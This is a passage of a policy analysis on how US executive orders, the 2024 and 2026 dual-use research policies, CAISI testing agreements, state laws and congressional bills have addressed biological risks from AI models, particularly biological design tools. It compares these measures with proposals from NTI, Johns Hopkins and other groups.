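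The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's advice to NIST also came after the order. The Center met AI companies and executive branch officials in late November 2023 and then advised NIST on the tasks in the order, according to its *Center for Health Security responds to NIST RFI*. In these two cases the government influenced the proposals.

### What the 2023 order required

The order's strongest provision on models was a reporting requirement based on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense. The Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, potential "dual-use foundation models". The computing threshold for reporting was lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences than for other models.

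Companies had to describe their training plans, who held the model's weights and how they protected both from theft. They also had to report the results of red-team tests and what they had done to make the model safer. NIST was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to include the results of any tests they had run on whether the model made it easier for people outside governments to develop, acquire or use biological weapons.

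Executive Order 14110 required companies to report the results of tests but not to run them. Before NIST's guidance existed, a company that had never tested its model for biological risks could apparently comply by saying so. Carter and colleagues at NTI wanted developers to evaluate models before release, which the order did not require.

It is also unclear whether universities had to report. The provision on models refers to "companies", whereas the next one, on large computing clusters, also covers individuals and other organizations. The university group's genome model might therefore have been exempt from reporting even if it had been 50 times larger.

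Several other provisions gave work to federal agencies:

- The Energy Department had 270 days to plan tools for testing whether AI models could produce biological, chemical, nuclear and other threats, and to begin building them as far as its budget allowed.
- DHS had 180 days to report to the president on which types of model might help someone make such weapons. The report had to recommend ways to oversee the "training, deployment, publication, or use" of those models.
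- The Defense Department had 120 days to commission a National Academies study of how AI could raise or lower biological risks. The study also had to cover the security risks of training AI on the government's own pathogen data.
- The Commerce Department had 270 days to consult the public about models with open weights and to recommend policy to the president.

The order also required the Chief Data Officer Council, a group of officials who manage agencies' data, to write guidelines for finding federal data whose release could help someone develop biological or other weapons. Agencies then had 180 days to review all the data in their inventories and address the most serious risks, including the use of the data to train AI.

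On data policy, the government was ahead of the organizations advising it. Helena had asked for norms on datasets three months earlier, but this provision was more concrete than anything in Helena's summary of its statement. NTI was doubtful at the time about restricting data that were already public. The detailed Johns Hopkins plan for pathogen data came more than two years later.

### Section 6.2.2 of the DURC policy

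The May 2024 policy on dual-use research was the most direct opportunity to bring AI models under institutional review, but OSTP addressed them in only one paragraph, section 6.2.2.

In that paragraph, the U.S. Government encourages institutions to oversee in silico research, whoever funds it, if the resulting models could end up "directly enabling" someone to design a PEPP or a "novel biological agent or toxin". The institution should weigh the benefits and risks, including the potential for misuse, and decide whether the research should go ahead. If it does, the institution should, where appropriate, write a mitigation plan that covers how to share the results and datasets.

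The *US DURC PEPP Implementation Guidance*, which OSTP released with the policy, gives the example of a tool for predicting which mutations would make a pandemic pathogen more virulent, more transmissible or better at escaping antibodies. EVEScape, the model for predicting immune escape, is close to this description.

A team building such a tool would work through the same questions that the guidance recommends for laboratory experiments. The outcome could be full publication, partial publication or none. The guidance also suggests that the team talk to the institution's computer security staff and, if the team has questions, to the funding agency.

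How much research this covers depends on two phrases. "Directly enabling" seems to exclude most general protein and genome models, which would need further training or extensive expert work before they helped anyone design a pandemic pathogen. "Novel biological agent" is very broad, because the policy defines a biological agent as a microorganism or similar material that can cause disease or death in a human, an animal, a plant "or another living organism". Bacteria are living organisms, so on a literal reading a model that designs viruses to kill bacteria would qualify, even if nobody thinks the viruses could hurt people. Each institution would have to decide how to interpret the wording.

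The policy does not require any of this. Its requirements apply to work with biological agents and toxins in its two categories, and section 6.2.2 is under the heading "Research Outside of Policy Scope". Institutions may extend their reviews to such research, but the extension is not subject to the policy's oversight requirements.

The policy's funding penalties don't apply either, so an institution that ignores section 6.2.2 loses nothing.

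The guidance describes best practices for in silico research as still "under development" and says that conversations with institutions may help to shape later guidance. This may be why OSTP encouraged reviews rather than requiring them. It is a fair reason not to threaten a university's funding over a review that has no established method. But voluntary reviews produce few cases to learn from, particularly as the guidance doesn't ask institutions to report them.

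There is little evidence that outside organizations influenced this section of the policy. Before the policy came out, Helena had called for risk-benefit assessment of AI-enabled biology, and some of NTI's interviewees had suggested that institutional bodies ask for evaluations of models. But institutional review entities already weighed risks against benefits, so the similar wording is weak evidence of influence. The policy's introduction attributes the policy to the 2022 National Biodefense Strategy, a presidential memorandum and an act of Congress.

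### AISI's request for comment

In October 2024, AISI asked the public how to make biological and chemical models safer. NIST's *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024) defines these as models that help analyze, predict or generate new chemical or biological sequences, structures or functions. Its examples range from protein design tools to automated laboratories.

Its questions fall into five groups:

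- How can evaluators measure dangerous capabilities, and can one method work for many types of model?
- Which safeguards exist, from managing training data to offering a model only through an API, and which datasets would be most dangerous if someone used them to train a model further?
- What new risks arise when models work together, for example when an LLM operates a design tool?
- Do these models strengthen or weaken existing defenses such as DNA screening?
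- What research and cooperation should come next, and what could national AI safety institutes do?

These questions covered most of what Johns Hopkins and NTI had been working on, but AISI made no proposal and gave developers no new duties. It said that the answers "may inform" its approach. One of the replies was the Johns Hopkins Center's plan for combining institutional review, testing and managed access, so here too a government document led to a proposal.

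AISI's request cites the protein designers' 2024 statement of values and commitments, which more than a hundred people had signed, as evidence that scientists were already acting. This is the clearest official acknowledgement of outside work in these documents, and the statement came from scientists who build the tools. But AISI cited it as an example of good practice and did not say that the request's questions came from it.

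### The October 2024 memorandum

On October 24, 2024, President Biden issued the *National Security Memorandum on AI*, which the executive order had called for. The memorandum gave AISI 180 days to try to test at least two of the most advanced models before their release, including for their ability to speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons. Companies took part voluntarily. In the same period, AISI had to issue guidance for developers on measuring such abilities and checking whether safeguards work. If a model turned out to be seriously dangerous, AISI would send its developer the findings and any recommendations.

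Agencies also had to prepare classified tests, but work on biology was less advanced than work in other fields. The National Security Agency had 120 days to develop rapid classified testing for cyberattack risks, and the Energy Department had 120 days to work toward testing for nuclear risks. For biological and chemical risks, three agencies had 210 days to write a "roadmap", and the Energy Department had 270 days to start a pilot project. In the roadmap, the agencies had to consider how to keep other countries from mistaking the tests for weapons development. The Johns Hopkins Center raised the same danger with AISI that December.

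Two further provisions concerned the government's own work with biological models. Agencies that release models trained largely on biological or chemical data had to follow AISI's guidance, "as appropriate and feasible". Agencies developing such systems were to support new biosecurity tools, including ways to screen in silico research and orders sent to cloud laboratories. NTI had recommended checks on cloud laboratories' customers a year earlier, and the four-group reply to the commission had repeated the concern. Both came before the memorandum and dealt with a somewhat similar subject, but the memorandum did not require any cloud laboratory to use the screening tools it called for.

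The last two provisions matter most for academic researchers. The National Science Foundation (NSF) had 180 days, until April 22, 2025, to "seek to convene" universities and scientific publishers, who would develop voluntary standards for publishing computational models, datasets and methods that someone could misuse. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024) leaves out "seek", which makes the duty sound firmer than it was. OSTP and two other White House offices had 540 days, until April 17, 2026, to write guidance on the benefits and risks of in silico research.

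The plan for publication standards resembles the option that the staff of NSCEB had put forward in January 2024.

| | NSCEB staff option | Memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies | Defense, Energy, NSF and NIH, as examples | NSF, with Defense, Energy, Commerce, HHS and OSTP |
| Whom they would bring together | AI developers and scientific journals | Universities and scientific publishers |
| What the standards would cover | Computer code from potentially harmful models | Biological and chemical models, datasets and methods |
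| Safeguards for models already public | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Force | An option under consideration | NSF must try to hold the meeting; the standards are voluntary |

In both texts, science agencies bring publishers together to write standards for publishing potentially harmful models, and three of the agencies are the same. But these agencies fund much of the relevant research, and anyone who wanted publication standards would probably think to invite publishers. The memorandum also covers more than code, while the staff's option had the weakness of covering only code.

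Some of the memorandum's wording comes from the DURC policy. The memorandum describes models that could contribute to the production of "knowledge, information, technologies, and products" that people could misuse, and Section 6.2.2 of the policy uses almost the same words about computational biology. The memorandum also links the publication standards to the biological and data provisions of the 2023 executive order. The commission may have helped put publication standards on the agenda, and this is the closest its ideas on overseeing models came to matching policy. But the match is only partial, and it is due to the government's own earlier work.

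The four groups had warned the commission against a policy focused mainly on publication. The memorandum partly addressed this objection by also requiring guidance on the research itself, but that guidance was due almost a year after the publication standards.

### The National Academies workshop

On April 3 and 4, 2025, the National Academies hosted an NSF-sponsored workshop on publishing in silico biology. The proceedings, *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), record 250 participants from government, universities, companies, nonprofits, funders and publishers. The workshop's connection to NSF's task under the memorandum is an inference, based on the sponsor, the subject and the timing, less than three weeks before the deadline. The overview of the proceedings doesn't mention the memorandum. The proceedings present the views of individual participants, not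 agreed standards or recommendations.

People who worked on the earlier proposals had prominent roles. Sarah Carter, lead author on NTI's 2023 report, chaired a session on policy options. NTI's Jaime Yassif argued for managed access, with government funders paying much of the cost. Jaspreet Pannu, lead author on the Johns Hopkins papers on dangerous capabilities, helped present one group's conclusions. The proceedings cite work by both teams. Their influence on this government-funded discussion is documented, but it falls short of influence on policy.

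Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory said the laboratory was extending its existing reviews, including those for DURC and pandemic pathogens, to computational research, as section 6.2.2 encourages. The Energy Department laboratory uses computers to design antibodies, and most of its projects combine computing with experiments. Its staff and their partners in other agencies, companies and universities make decisions every day about releasing data and models. The rules for doing research safely were clear, but the rules for sharing the results were less clear. According to the National Academies, Brase said the laboratory lacked the tools and policies to make decisions about releases consistently or to defend them.

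This is only one laboratory, and it is unusually well equipped. If its staff found the decisions hard, a university biosafety committee with no computer scientists would probably find them harder.

Many participants favored a tiered system. Most projects would pass quickly through a light check, but a "yes" to a question such as "Could this increase virulence?" would lead to a closer review. Some suggested that researchers register projects in advance with either a campus committee or a new outside body. Others wanted an advisory group of federal agencies to help with difficult cases. Participants also discussed "if-then" commitments, which resemble the thresholds and matching responses that Pannu and colleagues wanted developers to set in advance.

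Brase doubted that tiered access would work for finished tools. A design system is hard to release in stages, because people either have it or they don't, and "once anybody gets access to it, it's out of your control". This is a good objection to handing out copies under different conditions, but a weaker one to access through an API, which NTI prefers.

Other participants described a problem with the light check itself. According to the National Academies, most of them saw a significant risk that individually harmless pieces of research could add up to something dangerous. If one study showed how to get from A to B and another how to get from B to C, reviewers who looked at each separately could pass both, even though together the studies would show how to get from A to C.

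Reviewers may also disagree about the same work. In Microsoft's test of DNA screening, which James Diggans of Twist Bioscience worked on, reviewers' opinions on what to publish depended largely on their own tolerance for risk. The most cautious reviewers tended to have the most influence, because the authors kept removing information until everyone was satisfied. EvolutionaryScale had an easier time when it consulted experts about its model, ESM3. Nick Sofroniew said the company asked them to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks. That probably made agreement easier, but it could also lead reviewers to overlook risks that appear only when someone combines the model with a later tool.

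Several speakers agreed with the four groups' warning about publication. Michael Imperiale, a former NSABB member, said that "the publication stage is way too late in the process". The American Society for Microbiology's journals had asked authors for changes after dual-use reviews but had never rejected a paper on those grounds. Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison pointed out that many developers of AI tools don't care about publications and post their models online, so journal standards would not affect them.

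### Duties, voluntary guidance and studies

| Idea | What the government did with it | Force | Evidence of influence by the four organizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the government about models and test results | 2023 order | Duty on companies | Precedence for Helena |
| Security review of federal data | 2023 order | Duty on agencies | Precedence for Helena, on datasets in general |
| Institutional review of in silico research | 2024 DURC policy; further guidance ordered in the memorandum | Voluntary | Precedence for Helena and NTI's interviewees |
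| Government testing of advanced models | Memorandum | Duty on AISI to seek tests; voluntary for companies | Precedence for Johns Hopkins |
| Publication standards | Memorandum | Duty on NSF to try to convene a meeting; voluntary for researchers | Precedence and a partial match for NSCEB |
| Limits on open weights | Consultation under the 2023 order | Study only | Precedence for Helena, on access to powerful models |
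| Managed access to biological models | Question in AISI's request | Study only | Precedence for NTI and Helena |

The only new duty for private developers of AI models was to report, and it lasted until January 2025. Federal agencies had the other duties, and most of them had to write guidance, review data or prepare tests. University researchers who build biological models received encouragement and the prospect of voluntary standards. If they also bought synthetic DNA with federal money, the screening rules applied to the purchase.

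The government did not adopt the most demanding proposals from Johns Hopkins and the four-group reply, which would have required developers to test high-risk models before release. An agency could ask for such tests under the 2024 memorandum, but a company could refuse.

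## What happened to those ideas in 2025 and 2026?

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his new term, ending developers' duty to report. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have required developers to report every quarter, but had not finalized it when Biden left office. The revocation also removed the legal basis for the order's security review of federal data.

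Some of the work the order had started continued without it. The National Academies' study of AI and biology, which the Defense Department had commissioned because of the order, came out in March 2025. The consultation on open weights had already ended in July 2024, when a Commerce Department agency advised the government to monitor open models but not restrict them for the time being. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further in favor of open models. It left the decision about releasing a model to its developer and asked agencies to create a supportive environment for developers who chose openness. The plan contains nothing like the managed access to biological design tools that NTI had promoted since 2023.

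Trump's January order did not revoke the October 2024 memorandum by name, but it told the national security adviser to review every Biden-era national security memorandum within 45 days and recommend which to rescind. It is unclear what the review decided about this one. The NSF-sponsored workshop of April 2025, which was probably a response to the memorandum's call for publication standards, produced no standards. OSTP and two other White House offices were due to issue guidance on the benefits and risks of in silico research by April 17, 2026, but they may never have finished it. A government policy on high-risk biology, issued three months after that deadline, does not mention the guidance and instead has OSTP convene a group to monitor the field.

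### Testing under a new name

Government testing of models continued. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned AISI into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for regulation, but kept biosecurity among the risks the center would evaluate.

The AI Action Plan followed a month later. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* quotes its warning that AI could "create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens". The plan gave CAISI the lead in evaluating frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose models, for national security risks, including biological weapons. CAISI would work with developers and other agencies on these evaluations, and with national security agencies and research institutions to keep its tests up to date.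 The plan did not set up a separate testing program for BDTs.

Hopkins and colleagues at Johns Hopkins had asked the administration for biosecurity tests of this kind that March. Their letter replied directly to the consultation on the plan, so it is better evidence of influence than an earlier report that officials may never have read. But it was one of more than 10,000 replies, and Biden's memorandum had already given AISI the task. The government's continuation of that work explains the passage at least as well as the letter does.

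### The order on biological research

Institutional review of dual-use research changed much more. On May 5, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" (DGOF) research until a new policy was in place. The order also gave OSTP 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy on dual-use research, which had been due to take effect on May 6. The new version was to have stronger independent oversight, audits and penalties.

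NIH began to carry out the suspension in June 2025. The University of Maine's *New NIH “Dangerous Gain-of-Function” Research Requirements for Notification, Suspension, or Termination* (2025) gave researchers NIH's definition, which covered work on a disease-causing agent or toxin that enhances its pathogenicity or increases its transmissibility. NIH took the definition from the order, which also limited it to research that could have significant consequences for society and that sought or achieved one of seven listed outcomes. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, the government paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis.

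The 120 days ran out in early September 2025. The new policy is dated July 20, 2026, more than ten months later, and the White House released it on July 28.

### How the July 2026 policy works

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the 2024 policy and its predecessors. It covers research with any biological agent and no longer depends on a list of pathogens. Research is classed as dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) if it could have "significant negative societal consequences" and "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes. These include greater transmissibility, a changed host range, resistance to treatment and the revival of an extinct agent. Agencies may not fund DGOF research. They can still fund "potential DGOF" research, which could lead to one of the same outcomes, after a review.

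Under the older rules, the university and the funding agency could approve the virologist's experiment on how avian flu could come to infect new species if she had a good mitigation plan. Now the project is ineligible, whatever her plan, if she means to change the virus's host range and the result could do serious harm to society.

If the researcher instead plans to work with existing strains, and a change of host is possible but not intended, she must decide before applying whether the project is DGOF or potential DGOF, and attest to her answer in writing. If she thinks it may be either, she and her university's IRE carry out an initial risk-benefit analysis. The IRE still needs at least five members with enough expertise in the life sciences. A designated university official certifies the application, and the university attests that the researcher has classified the project correctly.

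If the agency is interested in funding the work, the researcher and the IRE write a full assessment and a mitigation plan. Both go to the main new institution, a single "independent third-party review body" for the whole government. Its members are to be officials and experts in fields ranging from microbiology and clinical medicine to cybersecurity and law enforcement. The body should make its recommendation within 90 days where practicable, and the agency then decides. If the researcher gets the grant, the IRE checks at least once a year that she is following the plan. If the work ever looks like it may be DGOF, she must stop at once and tell the university and the agency within 24 hours.

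The reviewers are "third-party" only in that they are independent of the office that wants to fund a project. They are not independent of the government, because federal funding agencies set up the review body and officials sit on it.

| | 2024 policy | July 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| What brings work into scope | Listed outcomes, with categories of pathogen | Listed outcomes with any biological agent, if the consequences could be serious |
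| The most dangerous experiments | Eligible for funding with an approved plan | Ineligible |
| First review | Investigator and IRE | Investigator and IRE |
| Review outside the institution | Funding agency, with a panel at department level for pandemic pathogens | Funding agency, with one government-wide body for all potential DGOF research |
| Purpose of the mitigation plan | To reduce the risks of the work | To change the work so that no DGOF research takes place |
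| Purely computational work | Voluntary review of models that could directly enable someone to design a dangerous agent | "Not prohibited", with one exception |

The policy's wording on mitigation plans is hard to follow. Under the policy's definition, a plan is not a way to allow DGOF "or potential DGOF research", but elsewhere the policy allows potential DGOF research after review. The definition probably means that a plan should remove whatever made the project potential DGOF research, but funding agencies will have to decide how to interpret it.

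Because the system begins with investigators' own answers, the review body may randomly audit negative attestations, meaning those in which an investigator answered "no". It can audit up to 25 percent of them each year but is not required to audit any. An institution can lose its current federal funding over a violation, along with its eligibility for life-sciences funding for up to five years.

So the university keeps its committee, and it still supervises the project and handles most of the paperwork. It must also look for risky work that it does without federal money and report that work every year. The central body takes over the outside review that funders and their departments used to do.

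Several of the policy's features resemble earlier proposals, but none of those proposals matches closely in its details. Helena had asked for independent review in 2023, the Institute for Progress had asked for spot audits of institutional reviews, and both the Johns Hopkins researchers and NSCEB had criticized lists of pathogens. Executive Order 14292 had already required audits and independent oversight. The Risky Research Review Act, which Senator Rand Paul first introduced in 2024, is a closer match for the central body because it would create an independent board to review risky research before agencies fund it. The only distinctive wording that can be traced comes from the government itself. The policy still excludes outcomes that experts consider "technically possible, but highly unlikely", a phrase from OSTP's September 2023 notice.

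### What "not prohibited" means for AI models

The policy covers computational work in one paragraph. It applies to proposals that include plans to make or modify a computer-designed biological agent, if the agent would meet the definition of DGOF or potential DGOF research. Purely computational research is "not prohibited", even if its purpose is to design new biological agents, unless an entity of concern takes part. OSTP will convene an interagency group to monitor AI and biology.

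Permitted work can still be subject to assessment. The policy defines "life sciences research" as "all disciplines, methodologies, and applications of biology", explicitly including bioinformatics. An institution that receives federal money for life sciences must evaluate all such research against the policy's definitions, whoever funds it. A university group that trains a genome model is therefore doing life sciences research, and the university has to check whether the project is DGOF, potential DGOF or international research of concern. If the group applies for a federal grant, the principal investigator has to attest to the result.

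But the check will usually be short. Both DGOF categories cover research "with a biological agent", and the definition of an agent refers to microorganisms, infectious material and their components. A file of sequences isn't infectious, so an investigator whose project is done wholly by computer would naturally answer "no". The investigator attests to that, and the group carries on. The policy doesn't require the group to say what the finished model could do, how they will test it or whether they will publish the weights.

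The sentence could also be read as only lifting the ban, so that a model for designing dangerous viruses could still count as *potential* DGOF research and go to the central body. If a computational project could never be DGOF research, there would be little need to state that the policy doesn't prohibit it. The policy's broad idea of harm gives this reading some support, since "significant negative societal consequences" can include an information hazard, and investigators must consider "informational" risks. But the phrase "with a biological agent" is strong evidence against it. CITI Program, in its explainer on the policy, also takes the narrower view that the requirements apply when someone plans to make or modify an agent, or when an entity of concern is involved.

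The exception for entities of concern exists because the policy's definition of international research covers "life sciences research" in general and doesn't require a biological agent. Agencies may not fund research conducted in a country of concern, or research conducted abroad by an institution or person of concern. If the university group shared the training of its genome model with a laboratory in such a country, the project would become ineligible for federal money, even though the model would be no more dangerous. Working with a partner in any other country with weak oversight could also lead to a risk assessment, if the research could reasonably pose a threat. The policy's only firm restriction on models therefore depends on where the work takes place and who does it abroad. This is closer to NSCEB's worry about rival countries than to anything Johns Hopkins or NTI proposed for models.

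Institutional oversight of models has become weaker in one respect. Section 6.2.2 of the 2024 policy encouraged institutions to weigh the risks and benefits of the most worrying models and to plan how to share them. The 2026 policy that replaced it has no similar passage. Few universities may have followed the old advice, but it gave willing committees a mandate and a set of questions to ask. Committees must now classify the project but have little reason to go further.

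Immune-escape models like EVEScape are close to the 2024 guidance's example of a tool to review. Under the new policy, a team could build such a model and release it after a negative attestation. A team that wanted to make the predicted variants in a laboratory would need the full review or would get no funding. The government has chosen to intervene when someone tries to physically make what was designed, as it does with DNA screening. Earlier in 2026, Hanke and colleagues at Johns Hopkins had argued for intervening before anyone trains the model.

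The monitoring group might eventually change this. The policy gives it only the task of monitoring, although Nextgov describes it as an oversight body that will review how people use and develop AI in biology. The group has no stated power over a project, no deadline and no duty to publish. OSTP must review the whole policy at least every four years and take new technology into account, so the group's findings would be useful in those reviews.

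### Reactions and unfinished rules

NIH director Jay Bhattacharya called the policy "groundbreaking" in NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) and presented it as the first explicit ban on DGOF research. Scientists were divided. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a digest of press coverage, reports that even some supporters of tighter rules feared vague wording would make it harder to tell which studies the government will fund.

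Marc Lipsitch, a lead signatory of the 2023 Johns Hopkins reply to OSTP, has long advocated stricter oversight. According to Huxiu, he thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict because so much about how it will work in practice is uncertain. Gigi Gronvall of the Johns Hopkins Center was harsher and thought the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research.

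The tuberculosis projects illustrate the critics' concern. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so an experiment with the bacterium is unlikely to start a pandemic. Some of the paused work was on antibodies and had no direct connection to a pathogen. These projects were paused even though the 2025 order already applied only to research that could have significant consequences for society. The new policy keeps that limit and gives examples of such consequences, but a cautious university that could lose five years of funding still has a strong reason to report doubtful cases. The criticism was mainly about laboratory work. A rule that deters virologists from harmless experiments and barely affects AI models would be a poor fit for the concerns that the four organizations raised.

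Much depends on guidance from the funding agencies, but the policy gives inconsistent deadlines for it. One section gives agencies 180 days, until January 16, 2027, and another gives them 120, until November 17, 2026. NIH used the shorter period in its notice to researchers, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), and added that the paused projects would stay paused until its own requirements were ready. They were still paused in September, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page. It is unclear whether agencies met the November deadline or the October 18 deadline for setting up the central review body.

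The guidance also has to settle which institutions need a committee. As CITI Program points out, one part of the policy requires an IRE only at institutions whose federally funded work has the potential to be DGOF, while another requires one at every institution with federal life-sciences money. The second version would require committees at many institutions that train biological models but never handle dangerous pathogens. Committee members would need expertise in life sciences, but the policy does not require anyone on the committee to understand AI.

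In August, NIH published a separate draft biosafety policy that is easy to confuse with this guidance. The policy would replace NIH's rules on engineered DNA and was open for comment until October 19. It would apply to biomedical research "in laboratory settings" with known or potential biohazards (NIH, 2026), so it would not cover AI models either.

### What CAISI can do

Institutional review is largely confined to the laboratory, so any federal check on a model itself has to come from testing. CAISI does a good deal of this testing. AISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI date from May 2026.

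NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply a version with weaker safeguards or none, so that evaluators can see what the model itself can do. Experts from other agencies can participate, and some testing can happen in classified settings. This is close to what the Johns Hopkins Center wanted for LLMs. But the announcement doesn't mention biology, so it doesn't show how many of the evaluations looked for biological risks.

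CAISI works by agreement. The announcement refers to "voluntary product improvements" and gives the center no power to demand a model or stop a release. Pannu asked Congress in December 2025 to give it more authority. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would establish the center in law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. A legal basis would make it harder for a later commerce secretary to close the center, but would not by itself give the center authority over developers.

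The center's independence is also in doubt. By November 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the president ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An evaluator whose findings could embarrass the White House or a favored company needs some distance from both, especially if the results stay secret.

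The newest federal process focuses on cyber capabilities rather than biological risks. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks companies to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that officials choose the models using a classified test of advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The federation objects that nobody outside can catch a mistake. A protein model that could design a new toxin would presumably score close to zero on a hacking test, so the order would not cover it.

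The same order offers "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, early access to frontier models. This is a form of managed access, but it entered federal policy through cybersecurity and does not cover the biological tools that NTI had in mind. The government has not published criteria for choosing the partners. It finalized its voluntary framework for testing models in August but had not released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

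The June order gives the government no authority to approve or block a model's release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Yet *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes approval before release as, in effect, the administration's current approach. Both accounts can be true because the government has other means of pressure, such as the export controls it lifted before Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5, and a company that depends on its goodwill may treat a request as an order. This pressure is hard to predict, and an academic group with a protein model is unlikely to face it.

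In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX and Nvidia signed a White House accord with four voluntary commitments on safety. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they have since accepted. By December 31, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due a month later. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Two of the companies also work on biological models, since Google DeepMind makes AlphaFold and Nvidia helped develop Evo 2. It is unclear whether the auditors will examine such models.

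### State laws and federal bills

The binding duties on developers come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and summarize their assessments when they release a new model. These risks include a model giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a biological weapon, if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

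Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and since amended to resemble California's law, requires such reports within 72 hours. It is due to take effect in January 2027. Neither law sets a standard that models must meet. Each company decides how much biological risk is acceptable, but it can be penalized if it hides its reasoning or departs from its own framework.

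These laws restore part of what Biden's order had required, but California's lacks the order's separate, lower computing threshold for biological models. Evo 2 falls far below California's general threshold. The California law also covers only general-purpose models trained on broad data, and few developers of biological models earn close to $500 million a year.

| Measure | Force on developers | Would it reach a biological design tool? |
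|---|---|---|
| July 2026 research policy | Condition of federal funding | The project needs classifying; the model needs no testing |
| CAISI's agreements | Voluntary | Only if a company that has signed one offers its tool |
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary | Almost certainly not, because the test is for cyber capabilities |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Unclear, and only at six companies |
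| California and New York laws | Binding, in New York from January 2027 | No, unless it is also a very large general-purpose model |
| SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills | None yet | Depends on how each defines the models it covers |

The last line of the table refers to three proposals in Congress that Hashim and colleagues judged to be the strongest as of early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with an evaluation program and the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and has no binding federal safety standards. Both acts would leave the testing to independent organizations.

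The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. It is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, a long time given how fast LLMs are improving.

None of the three would override stronger state laws. In June, by contrast, Trahan and Obernolte proposed overriding them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If such a provision returned, it could remove the only binding duties that now mention biological weapons.

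All three proposals would regulate frontier AI in general, which goes beyond what Bloomfield and colleagues asked for in 2024. But they may not cover specialized biological models, the Johns Hopkins researchers' main concern, because most of these models are small. If Congress identified frontier models by computing power, as California did, the law would cover a large chatbot that can design proteins but not a small tool built only for that purpose. A list of dangerous capabilities that CAISI updated every few months, as Pannu suggested, could cover both.
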